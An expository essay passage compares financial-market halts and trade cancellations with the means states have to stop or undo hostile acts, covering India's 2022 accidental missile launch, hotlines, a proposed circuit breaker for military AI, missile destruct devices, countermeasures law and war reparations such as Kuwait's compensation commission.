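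Some winners were lucky because the exchange closed their bets near the bottom, shortly before prices rebounded. Others, like many traders in Hong Kong in 1987, held the contracts to offset losses on an asset they owned, in this case bitcoin, rather than to bet on a fall. Once an exchange closed the contracts, these traders had reason to sell their bitcoin too, which could push the price even lower.

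### Who chose to pay

Binance quickly paid about $283 million in compensation to one group of traders, who had used three tokens as security for their positions. One of the tokens, USDe, is designed to be worth a dollar. It fell to about 65 cents on Binance while staying close to a dollar on other venues. Because Binance valued the security at its own prices, it liquidated traders whose deposits would have been sufficient elsewhere.

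A few days later Binance announced another $400 million of support: $300 million in vouchers for customers with heavy liquidation losses and $100 million in loans for firms. It said it was not accepting liability. The vouchers went to traders whose positions had run out of margin, not to profitable traders whose gains had been cut short by auto-deleveraging.

Other platforms have paid voluntarily. Trade.xyz made a repayment in July 2026. That autumn, malicious code from an outside supplier hit customers of Polymarket, where people bet on events, during a trading halt of about an hour. IBTimes UK's *Polymarket Reveals $1.2M in Extra Payouts for Traders* (2026) reports that Polymarket would pay a further $1.2 million to about 5,500 accounts, an average of about $220 each.

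A firm that pays in this way is protecting its business. Binance and Bybit needed customers to keep leaving money with them, and both could afford to pay. A firm has less reason to pay when it thinks its systems worked properly, as Kraken did. In a market that no firm runs, such as the sterling market, no one has this motive, and Sports Direct had no operator to ask for payment.

Sterling regained most of its fall within minutes, and bitcoin recovered part of its fall within days, though no authority had halted either market. This weakens the case that the five-second pause in Chicago saved the market in 2010. But these examples overstate how reliably markets recover, because people call a fall a flash crash only if the price comes back. Bitcoin fell again after its October 2025 crash, and by late November it was well below that crash's low.

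Even when a price recovered, traders whose positions an exchange had already liquidated got their money back only if someone chose to compensate them.

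## Who can call a halt between rival states?

### A missile nobody meant to fire

At 6:43 p.m. on 9 March 2022, Pakistani radar operators picked up an object flying over northern India at more than twice the speed of sound. It headed south-west, turned north-west and crossed into Pakistan three minutes later. At 6:50 it crashed near the town of Mian Channu. By Pakistan's account, it flew for 6 minutes and 46 seconds and travelled 124 kilometres inside the country.

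The object was very probably a BrahMos, a cruise missile that India developed with Russia. It carried no warhead and injured nobody. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the BrahMos does not appear to have a self-destruct mechanism, so its crew could not stop it after launch. India could still have warned Pakistan through the hotline between the two armies' directors general of military operations, but Pakistani officials said that India did not use it. India made no public statement until 11 March, the day after Pakistan's armed forces described the crash to the press.

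Pakistan meanwhile had to act on what its radar showed. Its air force stopped all military and civilian flights for nearly six hours and reportedly put front-line bases and strike aircraft on high alert. The bases stayed on alert until 14 March, three days after India admitted the accident.

### India's findings and Pakistan's objections

India first blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance and called the accident "deeply regrettable" (DW, *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan*, 2022). An air force inquiry later found that three officers had departed from standard procedures, and the government dismissed them on 23 August (Kadidal, *India fires three officers for accidental BrahMos launch*, 2022).

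More details emerged when one of the three took his case to the Delhi High Court. Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan* describes what the air force told the judges two years after the accident. The inquiry heard 16 witnesses and concluded that the missile's combat connectors were still attached to a junction box. The officer in charge of the convoy should have made sure the crews disconnected them before the launchers moved.

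This explains why the missile was closer to firing than it should have been, but it hardly explains why it fired. Indian defence sources had said that a launch requires someone to bypass mechanical and software locks and enter codes. A commentator in The Quint argued that no single person can launch a cruise missile, and found it exceptional that the government had dismissed officers without a trial. The Federation of American Scientists also noticed a commercial motive for blaming the officers. Six weeks before the accident, India had agreed to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for about $375 million, and careless officers are less likely than a faulty missile to put off buyers. The finding may well be right, but it comes from India's investigation of its own accident.

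Pakistan complained of this. It called India's explanation simplistic and wanted a joint inquiry, since the missile had landed on its territory. When India announced the dismissals, Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied in *Pakistan rejects India's purported closure of the incident* that India had never answered the request. Business Recorder's *FO rejects India's 'purported closure' of incident involving firing of missile* reports that the ministry also accused India of evading questions about its command and control system and safety procedures.

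After the nickel cancellation, the losing traders could sue the London Metal Exchange, and a regulator could investigate and fine it. Pakistan had no such body to turn to after India's missile launch and could do little more than complain. Cyprus Mail's *Pakistan demands joint probe into accidental India missile fire* (2022) reported that it asked the international community to play a role. Pakistan also approached the United Nations.

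The UN approach is on record partly because India's lawyer mentioned it. The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* reports that the lawyer told the Delhi judges that the accident could have led to war. The government was defending the dismissals, so it had a reason to stress how serious the mistake was, but this is still a striking concession about its own missile.

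### Why it went no further

The missile carried no warhead, which did most to limit the harm. Where it landed also helped, though the area was not quite empty. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, reported that it crashed in an open field, but DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* says that it damaged a wall in a residential area. The Federation of American Scientists matched videos of the site to a hotel just outside the town. Several airliners were also flying close to the missile's path.

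India may deserve some credit for where the missile came down. Indian defence sources said that it had followed the route it would take in a war, but that "certain factors" kept any target out of danger. The Federation of American Scientists infers that the crew may have loaded the route without choosing a final target. Some nuclear powers take a similar precaution by aiming their missiles at the open ocean in peacetime. Leaving out the final target would have been a fail-safe of the kind Scharre recommends, which a state builds into its own weapons.

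The missile also came at a fortunate time. Pakistani officials said they had not tried to shoot it down because their peacetime procedures differ from those in a crisis. In February 2019 the two air forces had bombed each other's territory, and in one such confrontation Pakistan activated the authority that controls its nuclear weapons, as a signal to India. In a crisis like that, Pakistani officers might have mistaken a single missile for the first of many. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan seeks joint probe into Indian missile fiasco* (2022) reports that Pakistan's foreign office warned that a misreading could lead to countermeasures in self-defence, given the short distances and response times.

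A misreading was quite possible, because the two countries still disagree about where the flight began. Pakistan said the missile came from near Sirsa, and Indian officials said near Ambala, almost 175 kilometres away. The Federation of American Scientists thinks India is more likely to be right. If so, Pakistan's radar missed the start of the flight, perhaps the first three minutes.

Pakistan chose not to retaliate, and both governments projected calm afterwards, according to CISAC's *Not much happened after India's accidental cruise missile launch into Pakistan*. Pakistan's restraint served the same purpose as a market backstop, but it came from the injured party, which could have retaliated.

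### Hotlines

A hotline is the fastest of the arrangements states use in place of a referee. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when some messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive. A call takes minutes, but a hotline binds neither side, and it works only if one side calls and the other answers and believes what it hears. India apparently failed to call Pakistan in 2022 after accidentally firing a missile into its territory. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined to take a call from his American counterpart.

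India and Pakistan had agreed in 1991 that each would promptly report and investigate any accidental violation of the other's airspace, such as this one. Moiz Khan, a researcher at CASS, a think tank in Islamabad, cites the agreement and concludes that India broke it. But nobody could penalise India, and Pakistan could only protest.

Another agreement, from 2005, requires 72 hours' notice before a missile test. Kimball (2022), in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, contrasts this with India's 48 hours of silence. The comparison is a little unfair, because the agreement covers planned tests of ballistic missiles, which are powered by rockets at launch and then fall in an arc. The BrahMos is a cruise missile, which flies under power like an aircraft. According to Khan, Pakistan proposed in 2005 that the agreement include cruise missiles, but India declined.

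### Rules for close encounters

Some agreements set limits on what officers may do, which are meant to make calling a halt unnecessary. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly shadowed and harassed each other, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in 1972. It requires ships to keep clear enough to avoid collisions and to signal what they are about to do, and it forbids simulated attacks, such as pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. Officers from the two navies meet every year to review complaints.

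The agreement binds only the two countries that signed it, but a captain can follow its rule immediately, without asking anybody. That makes it a more promising model for automated systems than a hotline. A programmer could write "do not aim a weapon at a ship that has not fired" into a drone's software, and the drone would follow that rule as fast as any other instruction.

But no referee enforces the agreement. A captain who breaks it may face a complaint at the next annual meeting, long after the encounter. The agreement also covers only the high seas. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea, in waters claimed by the Soviet Union. Serious incidents became less common after 1972, probably because neither navy wanted to lose a ship by accident. Rules of this kind help two sides avoid outcomes that neither wants, but they don't restrain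 a side that has decided to provoke the other.

### The Security Council

The United Nations Security Council comes closest to having an exchange's authority to call a halt. Under the UN Charter, its decisions bind every member state, and it can order a ceasefire, impose sanctions or authorise force. A decision needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it.

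The Security Council can demand a ceasefire only if no permanent member vetoes it, as two wars between India and Pakistan show. In 1965 the Council called for a ceasefire on 4 September and, when the fighting continued, demanded one on 20 September. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the demand, and the fighting stopped on 23 September. India and Pakistan went to war again in December 1971. India was winning, and the Soviet Union, which by then had a treaty of friendship with India, vetoed three draft resolutions that called for a ceasefire. The war ended after 13 days, when Pakistan's forces in the east surrendered.

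Even in the successful case, the ceasefire came 19 days after the first call for one, and two superpowers that were not fighting had to agree to it. When a permanent member is at war, it can veto any Security Council order to stop fighting. Russia did so on 25 February 2022, the day after it began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

The veto limits the Council most where people worry most about a flash war, because the United States, China and Russia each hold one. Their leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and called for reform of the United Nations in a joint peace declaration. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, reads the text as an agreement that none of the three should answer to anyone, including international courts and countries without a veto. That is a hostile reading, but the Charter does not oblige them to give up the veto and cannot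 be amended without their consent.

### Who stopped the fighting in May 2025?

An outside government can also persuade two rivals to stop, even if it has no authority over either. On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India fired missiles at targets inside Pakistan. Four days of air strikes, drone attacks and shelling followed before the fighting stopped on 10 May.

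India and Pakistan disagree about who arranged the ceasefire. President Trump announced it before either country did and said the United States had mediated it. His secretary of state said American officials had spent the previous 48 hours talking to both governments. Pakistan thanked Trump, but India said the two armies had settled the matter directly. According to India, Pakistan's director general of military operations telephoned his Indian counterpart at 3:35 p.m. Indian time, and they agreed to stop fighting at 5 p.m.

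Each government had a reason to prefer its version. Pakistan has long wanted outside powers involved in the Kashmir dispute, while India has long rejected their involvement. The two accounts also conflict less than they appear to. American pressure may have made both sides more willing to stop, while the hotline call settled when they would do it.

By India's timings, the armies took 85 minutes to go from the telephone call to the ceasefire. That is fast for diplomacy, but long enough for a missile to repeat the 2022 flight twelve times. The truce was shaky at first, with each side accusing the other of breaking it within hours. A mediator may persuade governments by offering aid or threatening to restrict trade, but it can't order them to stop. The call worked in 2025 because both governments were willing to end the fighting by the fourth day.

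### A circuit breaker for the battlefield

All these arrangements rely on people, who may be too slow if automated systems are driving the escalation. *Preventing a flash war*, a paper from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, therefore proposes an automatic halt. It was written by Kyle Brown, who commands an American infantry battalion; Julian Gould, a mathematician who has worked as a financial analyst; and Jesse Hamilton, who teaches military ethics and used to trade bonds.

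They doubt that keeping a person in charge of each decision is enough. Suppose an AI system warns a commander that Chinese paratroopers are heading for Taiwan and suggests several responses. The commander has a few minutes, too little time to check the warning or consult the contingency plans, and will probably approve whatever the system recommends. A program built to win battles may also recommend escalating because that looks best for its own side, even if both sides end up worse off when both escalate. If so, human approval delays the escalation without preventing it. They think something has to halt all sides.

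The proposed circuit breaker would use a measure of escalation, which could combine growth in the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. Arms treaties would require every state to build such a breaker into its military AI. If the measure rose too quickly, autonomous weapons and the programs that advise commanders would pause or scale back offensive action. Sensors and intelligence systems would keep running so that commanders could still see what was happening.

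As a hypothetical example, suppose a treaty sets the limit at a rise of 30 points in an hour. Two patrol drones exchange fire on a border, which adds 5 points. Each side's software sends more drones, and one side's drones open fire in a second place, which adds another 30. The total rise is now 35 points, which is above the limit, so the drones on both sides stop attacking. The radars and satellites stay on, and officers on both sides have time to telephone each other.

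In a market, the exchange triggers the circuit breaker, not the traders. Brown, Gould and Hamilton concede that combat has no such central control, which is the main difficulty, and that a traditional circuit breaker is therefore impractical there. They use the treaty as a substitute for the exchange.

They also consider the objection that a breaker could favour an aggressor who stays below the limit. In an example with the same invented numbers, an attacker seizes an island in stages, adding 10 points an hour for six hours. The defender then counter-attacks in force, adding 35 points at once. The breaker stops the counter-attack and leaves the attacker holding the island.

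They reply that the measure could include subtler kinds of aggression, and that the rules could let a defender respond in proportion. But someone would then have to decide who the defender was. In May 2025 India described its strikes as a response to the killings at Pahalgam, and Pakistan described its own as a response to India's. A program using either government's description would have exempted that government from the halt.

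They also reply that a short-term defeat for the defender is better than a wider war. This is a reasonable judgement for the world as a whole, but the state that would lose the island has to sign the treaty, and the argument is much less attractive to that state.

### Would it work as a halt?

A halt requires an authority that can impose it on everyone who could otherwise continue. Rival American exchanges stop together, but they all answer to the SEC. Brown, Gould and Hamilton's precedent among states is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which checks that states have given up such weapons. By 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. But its investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons after Syria joined in 2013.

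Software would be harder to inspect than stockpiles. An inspector can count and seal barrels of nerve agent, but a state could show an inspector a missile battery with a working breaker and install different code the next morning. It would also hesitate to show a rival its code, just as trading firms hesitate to show theirs to competitors.

The breaker would also cover only AI systems. Soldiers could keep firing ordinary artillery during the pause, much as traders sent their orders to other venues when the New York Stock Exchange slowed in 2010. A country that relied less on automation would give up less by pausing its AI systems.

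The parties must also agree in advance on how to measure danger. Everyone in a market sees the same share price, but India and Pakistan could not agree on where one missile was launched, even with days to investigate. In a battle, each side would hide its own forces, see only part of the enemy's and perhaps try to feed the enemy false readings. One side's breaker might then trip while the other's did not, which would be worse than having no breaker. A neutral body could calculate the measure from its own satellite data, but it would need to do so within minutes, and both states would have to trust it.

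The last requirement is that nobody should gain from ignoring the halt. An army that kept shooting for ten minutes while its enemy's weapons were paused might destroy many of those weapons. Each side would therefore want a way to switch off its own breaker, and would assume the other had one too.

These difficulties matter less when neither side wants the fight, much as market halts work better against a brief shortage of buyers than against real bad news. If two countries' drones have started a battle that both governments regret, a pause agreed in advance would give each a way to stop without seeming to give in. But if one government wants the war, the pause only delays it and may help whichever side cheats.

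The proposed measure has a gap even for accidents. A single stray missile adds no combatants and opens no lasting front, so the breaker would probably not have tripped in March 2022, though one missile can do enormous harm if it carries a nuclear warhead. But a breaker that tripped for every missile would constantly halt operations in any real conflict.

### Talks in late 2026

No government is negotiating a military equivalent of the market circuit breaker. The broadest talks on military AI concern autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. They take place in Geneva under a convention on conventional weapons that 128 countries have ratified. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*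 (2026) reports that when the meeting ended on 21 November, countries agreed to work on a possible accord until 2028 but did not commit to binding rules.

The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, whereas only five countries have a veto in the UN Security Council. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while campaigners also blamed the United States. A treaty that required human control could slow an automated exchange of fire, because a person would have to approve each attack, but the governments that were fighting would still decide whether to stop.

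The United States and China have gone further in talks with each other. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi widened this agreement in Shenzhen two years later. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that neither country should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved". Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work.

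The two countries also agreed at their Washington summit in September 2026 to set up a channel for communicating about incidents involving AI. The White House's one-sentence announcement, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), does not define an incident. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to China's foreign ministry, they would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Both arrangements would make it easier for the side responsible for an accident to explain it quickly, if it chose to call.

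There is less in place with Russia. In their Shenzhen declaration, the three countries repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, report that they also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, with no start date. Putin said the declaration would not force any country to comply, according to The Korea Times article of the same title (2026).

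The promise to keep a human involved would slow automated escalation more than any of the other commitments, if both countries kept it. A person needs time to decide, and that time gives the other side a chance to call. But the promise as Bessent described it covers major operations, and a flash war might begin with many minor ones. Two navies' drones could jam, ram and shoot at one another for several minutes before anyone had to approve a major strike, and that person would be relying on the same systems to learn how the fighting had started.

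## Can a hostile act between states be undone?

### Destroying a missile in flight

A halt does nothing about a missile that is already in the air. An exchange can cancel a bad trade after it has gone through, and the closest military counterpart is a device that lets a country destroy its own missile in flight. Missiles in test flights routinely carry one so that a range safety officer can destroy them if they stray off course, but American nuclear missiles on active duty do not.

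Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990) equipping missiles with a device to destroy them after an accidental or unauthorized launch. Since the 1960s the United States had fitted many nuclear weapons with electronic locks that open only with a closely held code. But in 1990 the thousands of nuclear weapons on its naval vessels had no such locks, and their safety depended on crews following procedures. Frankel's device would work whether or not the weapon had a lock.

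The owner would first have to detect the launch. Sensors near the silos could report it, and the satellites used to detect Soviet launches could also pick up the hot exhaust of American missiles. A cruise missile gives off too little heat for satellites to detect, so it would need a small transmitter to signal its launch.

Under Frankel's proposal, the people who could lawfully order a launch would then decide whether to destroy the missile. Lower down the chain of command, he wanted different people to handle launching and destroying, presumably so that an officer who fired a missile improperly could not also prevent its destruction.

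The order to destroy the missile would travel by satellite because the Earth's curvature blocks a direct signal. Frankel calculated that a satellite in high orbit would need a transmitter of no more than 12 watts, about the power of a household LED bulb.

Disarming the warhead would be the cheapest way to make the missile harmless, but the country in its path would still see it coming and might retaliate before it landed. Frankel therefore wanted the owner to tell that country the missile's exact position and course, then destroy it high above the Earth where foreign radar could watch. Even this might not convince that country, since the owner could stage an explosion that left the warhead intact. He thought the surest proof would be a very small nuclear explosion of the warhead, because satellites could detect the X-rays. A cruise missile could turn towards the open ocean, climb to where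 radar could see it and broadcast its change of course.

When Nasdaq cancels a trade, both traders know that it is void because they have already agreed to accept Nasdaq's decision. But a government that says it has destroyed its own missile has to convince its rival, which may have only minutes to decide whether to believe the claim.

### A promise to try

The United States and the Soviet Union had already promised something similar. Article 2 of their 1971 Accidents Agreement requires each country to warn the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to a nuclear explosion and risk war. The country that owns the weapon must also "make every effort to take necessary measures to render harmless or destroy such weapon".

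Frankel found that the United States had not deployed any means of doing this to a missile in flight. He searched the archives of the Air Force and several defence contractors and consulted former senior officials, including two secretaries of defence, but found no official study of the idea.

However, the clause requires only effort, which is less than Frankel suggests. A government with no way to destroy its missile could say that it had done everything in its power. The duty to warn is firmer, because any government can give a warning by telephone.

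### Who else might send the signal?

Strategic Air Command, which ran the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, accepted destruct devices on test missiles but refused them on operational ones because it feared that the Soviet Union might find a way to set off all the devices in mid-flight. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) recounts this objection from Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control*.

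Frankel replied that a well-designed code would be almost impossible to guess. Each missile would respond only to its own secret number, a string of 32 ones and zeros. There are 2³² such strings, so if the missile accepted 100 attempts, an enemy's chance of guessing correctly would be about one in 43 million.

Theft is a greater danger than guessing. To limit the damage a spy could do, Frankel wanted to change the codes regularly. The missile would generate a new code and combine it with a secret key before sending it to the control centre, which held a copy of the key. He gave an example with six digits:

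| | Digits |
|---|---|
| New destruct code | 0 1 1 0 1 0 |
| Secret key | 1 1 0 1 1 0 |
| Message sent | 0 1 0 0 1 1 |

Each digit of the message is 1 if the two digits above it match and 0 if they differ. An eavesdropper who sees only the message learns nothing about the code. The control centre recovers the code by applying the same rule to the message and its own copy of the key.

Frankel also suggested splitting each code between several sites, so that a spy would have to steal from more than one. As a last resort, a "disable code" could permanently switch off the destruct device. A president who had irrevocably decided to attack would send it, and any destruct codes the enemy had stolen would become useless.

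A president who launched missiles because of a warning could leave the device switched on and use the 20 minutes or so of flight to check whether the warning was real. The disable code is a good answer to the Air Force's objection, but a president who sent it would give up that chance to undo the launch. Frankel's system would therefore help most with a launch that nobody in authority had ordered.

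Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that a destruct device would make missiles more complicated and less reliable, though they disliked it less than a lock that could prevent a launch.

The disagreement shows why a power to cancel is much easier to create in a market than between states. Traders accept the London Metal Exchange's power to void their trades because the exchange is not trading against them. Elliott sued merely because it thought the exchange had listened too much to the other side. If a rival had held the power, Elliott would hardly have traded at all. A nuclear power's destruct system, if it worked, would be one of the most valuable things an enemy could steal.

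Handing the codes to a neutral body would not solve this. It could destroy a missile that either side had launched by mistake, but a spy inside it could disarm a whole country. Frankel thought the United States and the Soviet Union could share the satellites that relayed the signals, with each keeping its secret circuits in a separate package on board. Each country would therefore have controlled its own fail-safe, though each would have been safer if the other had one too.

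In September 2024, Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Levin, who runs a technology company, wrote that the United States still could not recall or disarm a land-based, sea-based or cruise missile after launch. As an example of the danger, they cited a false alarm in 1983, when a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that the alarm was false. If the Soviet Union had retaliated, its leaders would have discovered the mistake within minutes but been unable to correct it.

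Allen and Levin want the Pentagon to add a way of disarming warheads to Sentinel, the missile due to replace the fifty-year-old Minuteman III. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from the United States to Russia and could receive a signal for most of that time. For roughly the last minute, a layer of hot, electrically charged gas around the warhead blocks most radio contact. Allen and Levin argue that officials have badly underestimated how well modern encryption and tamper-resistant electronics could protect the system.

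They are probably right that the technology is much better than it was in 1990, but attackers' tools are much better too. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's former national security adviser, told Frankel that a president would want to hear there was no risk, which no engineer can promise.

### Acts that are easier to reverse

Most hostile acts are easier to reverse than a missile launch. A government can recall troops or reopen a sea route, though something is usually lost in the meantime.

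| Act | Example | How the effects ended | What stayed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilisation | India massed troops on Pakistan's border from December 2001 | India began withdrawing them in October 2002 | Soldiers killed or hurt by mines and accidents |
| Blockade | The US Navy barred ships carrying offensive weapons to Cuba in October 1962 | The United States lifted the blockade after four weeks | Little beyond delayed voyages |
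| Sanctions | The UN banned most trade with Iraq in August 1990 | The Security Council lifted the ban in 2003 | Almost 13 years of ordinary trade |
| Asset freeze | The United States froze Iranian assets in November 1979 | It released most of them from January 1981 | The use of the money for 14 months |
| Jamming | Interference with satellite navigation, which Estonia blamed on Russia, stopped Finnair flights to Tartu in 2024 | Flights resumed after about a month, using other navigation equipment | Passengers' time and the airline's income |
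| Cyber operation | The NotPetya program, which Western governments attributed to Russia, wiped computers in Ukraine and abroad in 2017 | Companies rebuilt their systems | Erased data and roughly $10 billion in damage |
| Destruction | Iraqi forces set fire to about 700 Kuwaiti oil wells in 1991 | Crews put out the fires in about ten months | Burnt oil and polluted land |

The type of act is only a rough guide to whether it can be undone. A cyber operation can be almost fully reversible if the attacker encrypts the victim's files and later hands over the key. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand that implied the files could be recovered, but its makers had no working way to restore them. The body that imposed sanctions can lift them with a vote, but this can't bring back a patient who died for lack of medicine. Similarly, ending jamming can't undo an aircraft crash it caused.

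A rival's response can also make an act hard to reverse. On 29 July 1914 Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilisation of the Russian army. He cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the German emperor, then ordered it again the next day under pressure from his ministers and generals. Germany, whose war plan depended on moving before Russia was ready, declared war on 1 August. If the Tsar had cancelled the mobilisation again on 2 August, he could have sent his own soldiers home but not Germany's. An exchange has a milder version of this problem when it voids a purchase after the buyer has resold the shares.

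Frozen money is the easiest thing to give back, because it still exists. After Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the United States froze about $12 billion of Iranian assets. The two governments did not trust each other enough to exchange money for hostages directly, so Algeria acted as an intermediary. The United States moved about $8 billion into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. When Algeria certified that the 52 hostages had left Iran, the money became available to settle Iran's debts and to pay Iran.

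For one day, the two enemies had something like a clearing house. A third party held the money, so neither side had to deliver first and hope the other would follow. Algeria had no authority over either government and could not have forced them to negotiate, but once they wanted to undo what they had done, it could make the exchange safe.

The largest freeze today is of the Russian central bank's reserves, which Western governments froze after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. About €210 billion of these reserves is in the European Union, according to Euronews' *Four EU countries renew push to use Russian assets to support Ukraine* (2026). Most of that is at Euroclear, a Belgian company that settles trades in shares and bonds. If Russia and the EU reached an agreement, Euroclear could release the money with a few entries in its records. But if the EU gave the money to Ukraine and Ukraine spent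 it, the EU would have to find another €210 billion to reverse its decision.

The European Commission tried to avoid this problem in 2025. It proposed lending the cash to Ukraine while Russia kept its claim on the reserves. Ukraine would repay the loan only if Russia paid for the damage it had caused. Belgium feared that it might have to repay Russia at short notice, and EU governments decided to borrow on the financial markets instead. In August 2026, four countries pressed again to use the Russian money.

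They have not succeeded so far. The EU's ambassador to Ukraine told a conference in Kyiv that including Russia's frozen assets in talks on the next long-term budget would make agreement impossible (Shandra, 2026, *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*). On the same day, the Commission proposed a further loan of €45 billion to Ukraine.

### A legal preference for reversible acts

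International law gives injured states a reason to choose measures they can reverse. A state that has been wronged may respond with a countermeasure, which means breaking one of its own obligations to the wrongdoer, for instance by suspending a trade treaty. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for countermeasures in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility.

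Article 49 says that a countermeasure must aim to make the other state comply with its obligations. The injured state must also, as far as possible, act in such a way as "to permit the resumption of performance of the obligations in ...". According to the Commission's commentary, *Countermeasures*, this means the effects must be reversible as far as possible. The Commission wants states to use countermeasures to bring a wrongdoer back into compliance, not to punish it.

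An airline dispute is a good example. In 1978 France stopped the American airline Pan Am from using a smaller aircraft for the last part of its route to Paris. The United States thought this broke their aviation treaty and ordered a halt to some of Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The two countries then agreed to arbitration, and the United States withdrew the order before it took effect. The arbitrators later found that the United States had been entitled to issue it.

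A countermeasure must also be proportionate, and the injured state must first demand that the wrongdoer comply and offer to negotiate. No official checks any of this beforehand, so the injured state judges its own case. If it is wrong, it has itself broken the law. The market equivalent would be letting a trader who felt cheated withhold payment on other trades until the matter was settled.

The words "as far as possible" give states considerable leeway. According to the Commission, a state with several lawful and effective options should choose one that lets it resume its obligations later, but some effects will be permanent whatever it does. For example, if a country refuses to warn its neighbour before releasing water from a dam, a warning the following week is useless. In a 1997 case about Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main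 court, said that a countermeasure must be reversible, but it decided the case on the ground that the diversion was disproportionate.

The rule bears directly on the Russian reserves. A freeze is one of the Commission's examples of a countermeasure, and it is easy to lift. Confiscation would be much harder to reconcile with Article 49. There is also some doubt about whether EU countries can rely on the rule at all, because Russia invaded Ukraine and not them. The commentary calls countermeasures by states other than the injured one controversial and says there is little state practice on them.

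The rule also covers only peaceful measures. Separate law governs the use of force, and it does not require a missile strike to be reversible. The preference for reversible acts is therefore strongest for the measures likely to do the least damage.

### The duty to repair

A state that breaks international law and causes harm owes full reparation. The classic statement of this rule comes from a dispute over a nitrate factory at Chorzów, in a part of Upper Silesia that passed from Germany to Poland after the First World War. Poland took over the factory from its German owners in 1922. In 1928 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, held that reparation must, as far as possible, "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act" and restore the situation that would probably have existed without it.

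The Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) gives the modern wording. Article 31 requires full reparation for the injury, including moral damage such as pain or insult. Under Article 35, the responsible state must first restore what it took, unless this is materially impossible or would be a burden out of all proportion to the benefit. Article 36 requires payment for any remaining damage that has a financial value, including lost profits.

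Suppose a state seizes a factory worth $40 million for two years, during which the owner would have earned $3 million a year. The state can return the factory and pay $6 million for lost earnings. If it bombs the factory and rebuilding takes two years, it owes $40 million for the building and machines plus the same $6 million. On paper, the owner ends up equally well off in both cases. But the bombing destroys the factory, so the state has to spend $40 million of its own wealth to replace what it could otherwise have returned.

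The Chorzów case also shows how much reparation depends on agreement between the parties. The court could hear the case only because Germany and Poland had agreed by treaty to let it decide such disputes. The two states settled before the court's experts had finished valuing the factory, so the judges never fixed a sum.

Two later cases had opposite results. In 1986 the ICJ found that the United States had acted unlawfully by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours, and owed reparation. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Nicaragua dropped its claim in 1991, after a change of government, before the court had set an amount. Uganda began paying the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2022, after the ICJ ordered it to pay $325 million for its part in a war there. Congo had asked for more than $11 billion. Uganda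 paid although nobody had defeated it or threatened it with force, so states do sometimes obey a court's order to pay reparation.

### Kuwait's 31 years

The most complete attempt to repair the damage of a war followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. An American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out in February 1991. That spring the Security Council affirmed that Iraq was liable for the direct losses it had caused, and set up a commission to decide claims and a fund to pay them. The money would come from Iraq's oil revenue, at first up to 30 per cent of it.

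The United Nations Compensation Commission received about 2.7 million claims for a total of $352 billion, according to its final report, contained in *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council* (2022). By 2005 it had awarded $52.4 billion, about 15 per cent of the amount claimed, to some 1.5 million claimants. It made the last payment in January 2022, nearly 31 years after the Security Council created it.

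The commission attributes the gap between claims and awards to careful checking. Its panels rejected losses that the invasion did not directly cause and reduced claims that lacked evidence. The figures do not show how much genuine loss went uncompensated, since some claimants probably asked for too much and others could not prove what they had lost.

To deal with so many claims, the commission worked more like an insurer than a court. People who had fled Iraq or Kuwait could receive a fixed $2,500 without a detailed review. The commission paid the same sum for a serious injury or the death of a close relative, up to $10,000 per family. People with larger losses could also claim in other categories. The commission had paid these injury and death awards in full by the end of 1996, before it turned to large companies and governments.

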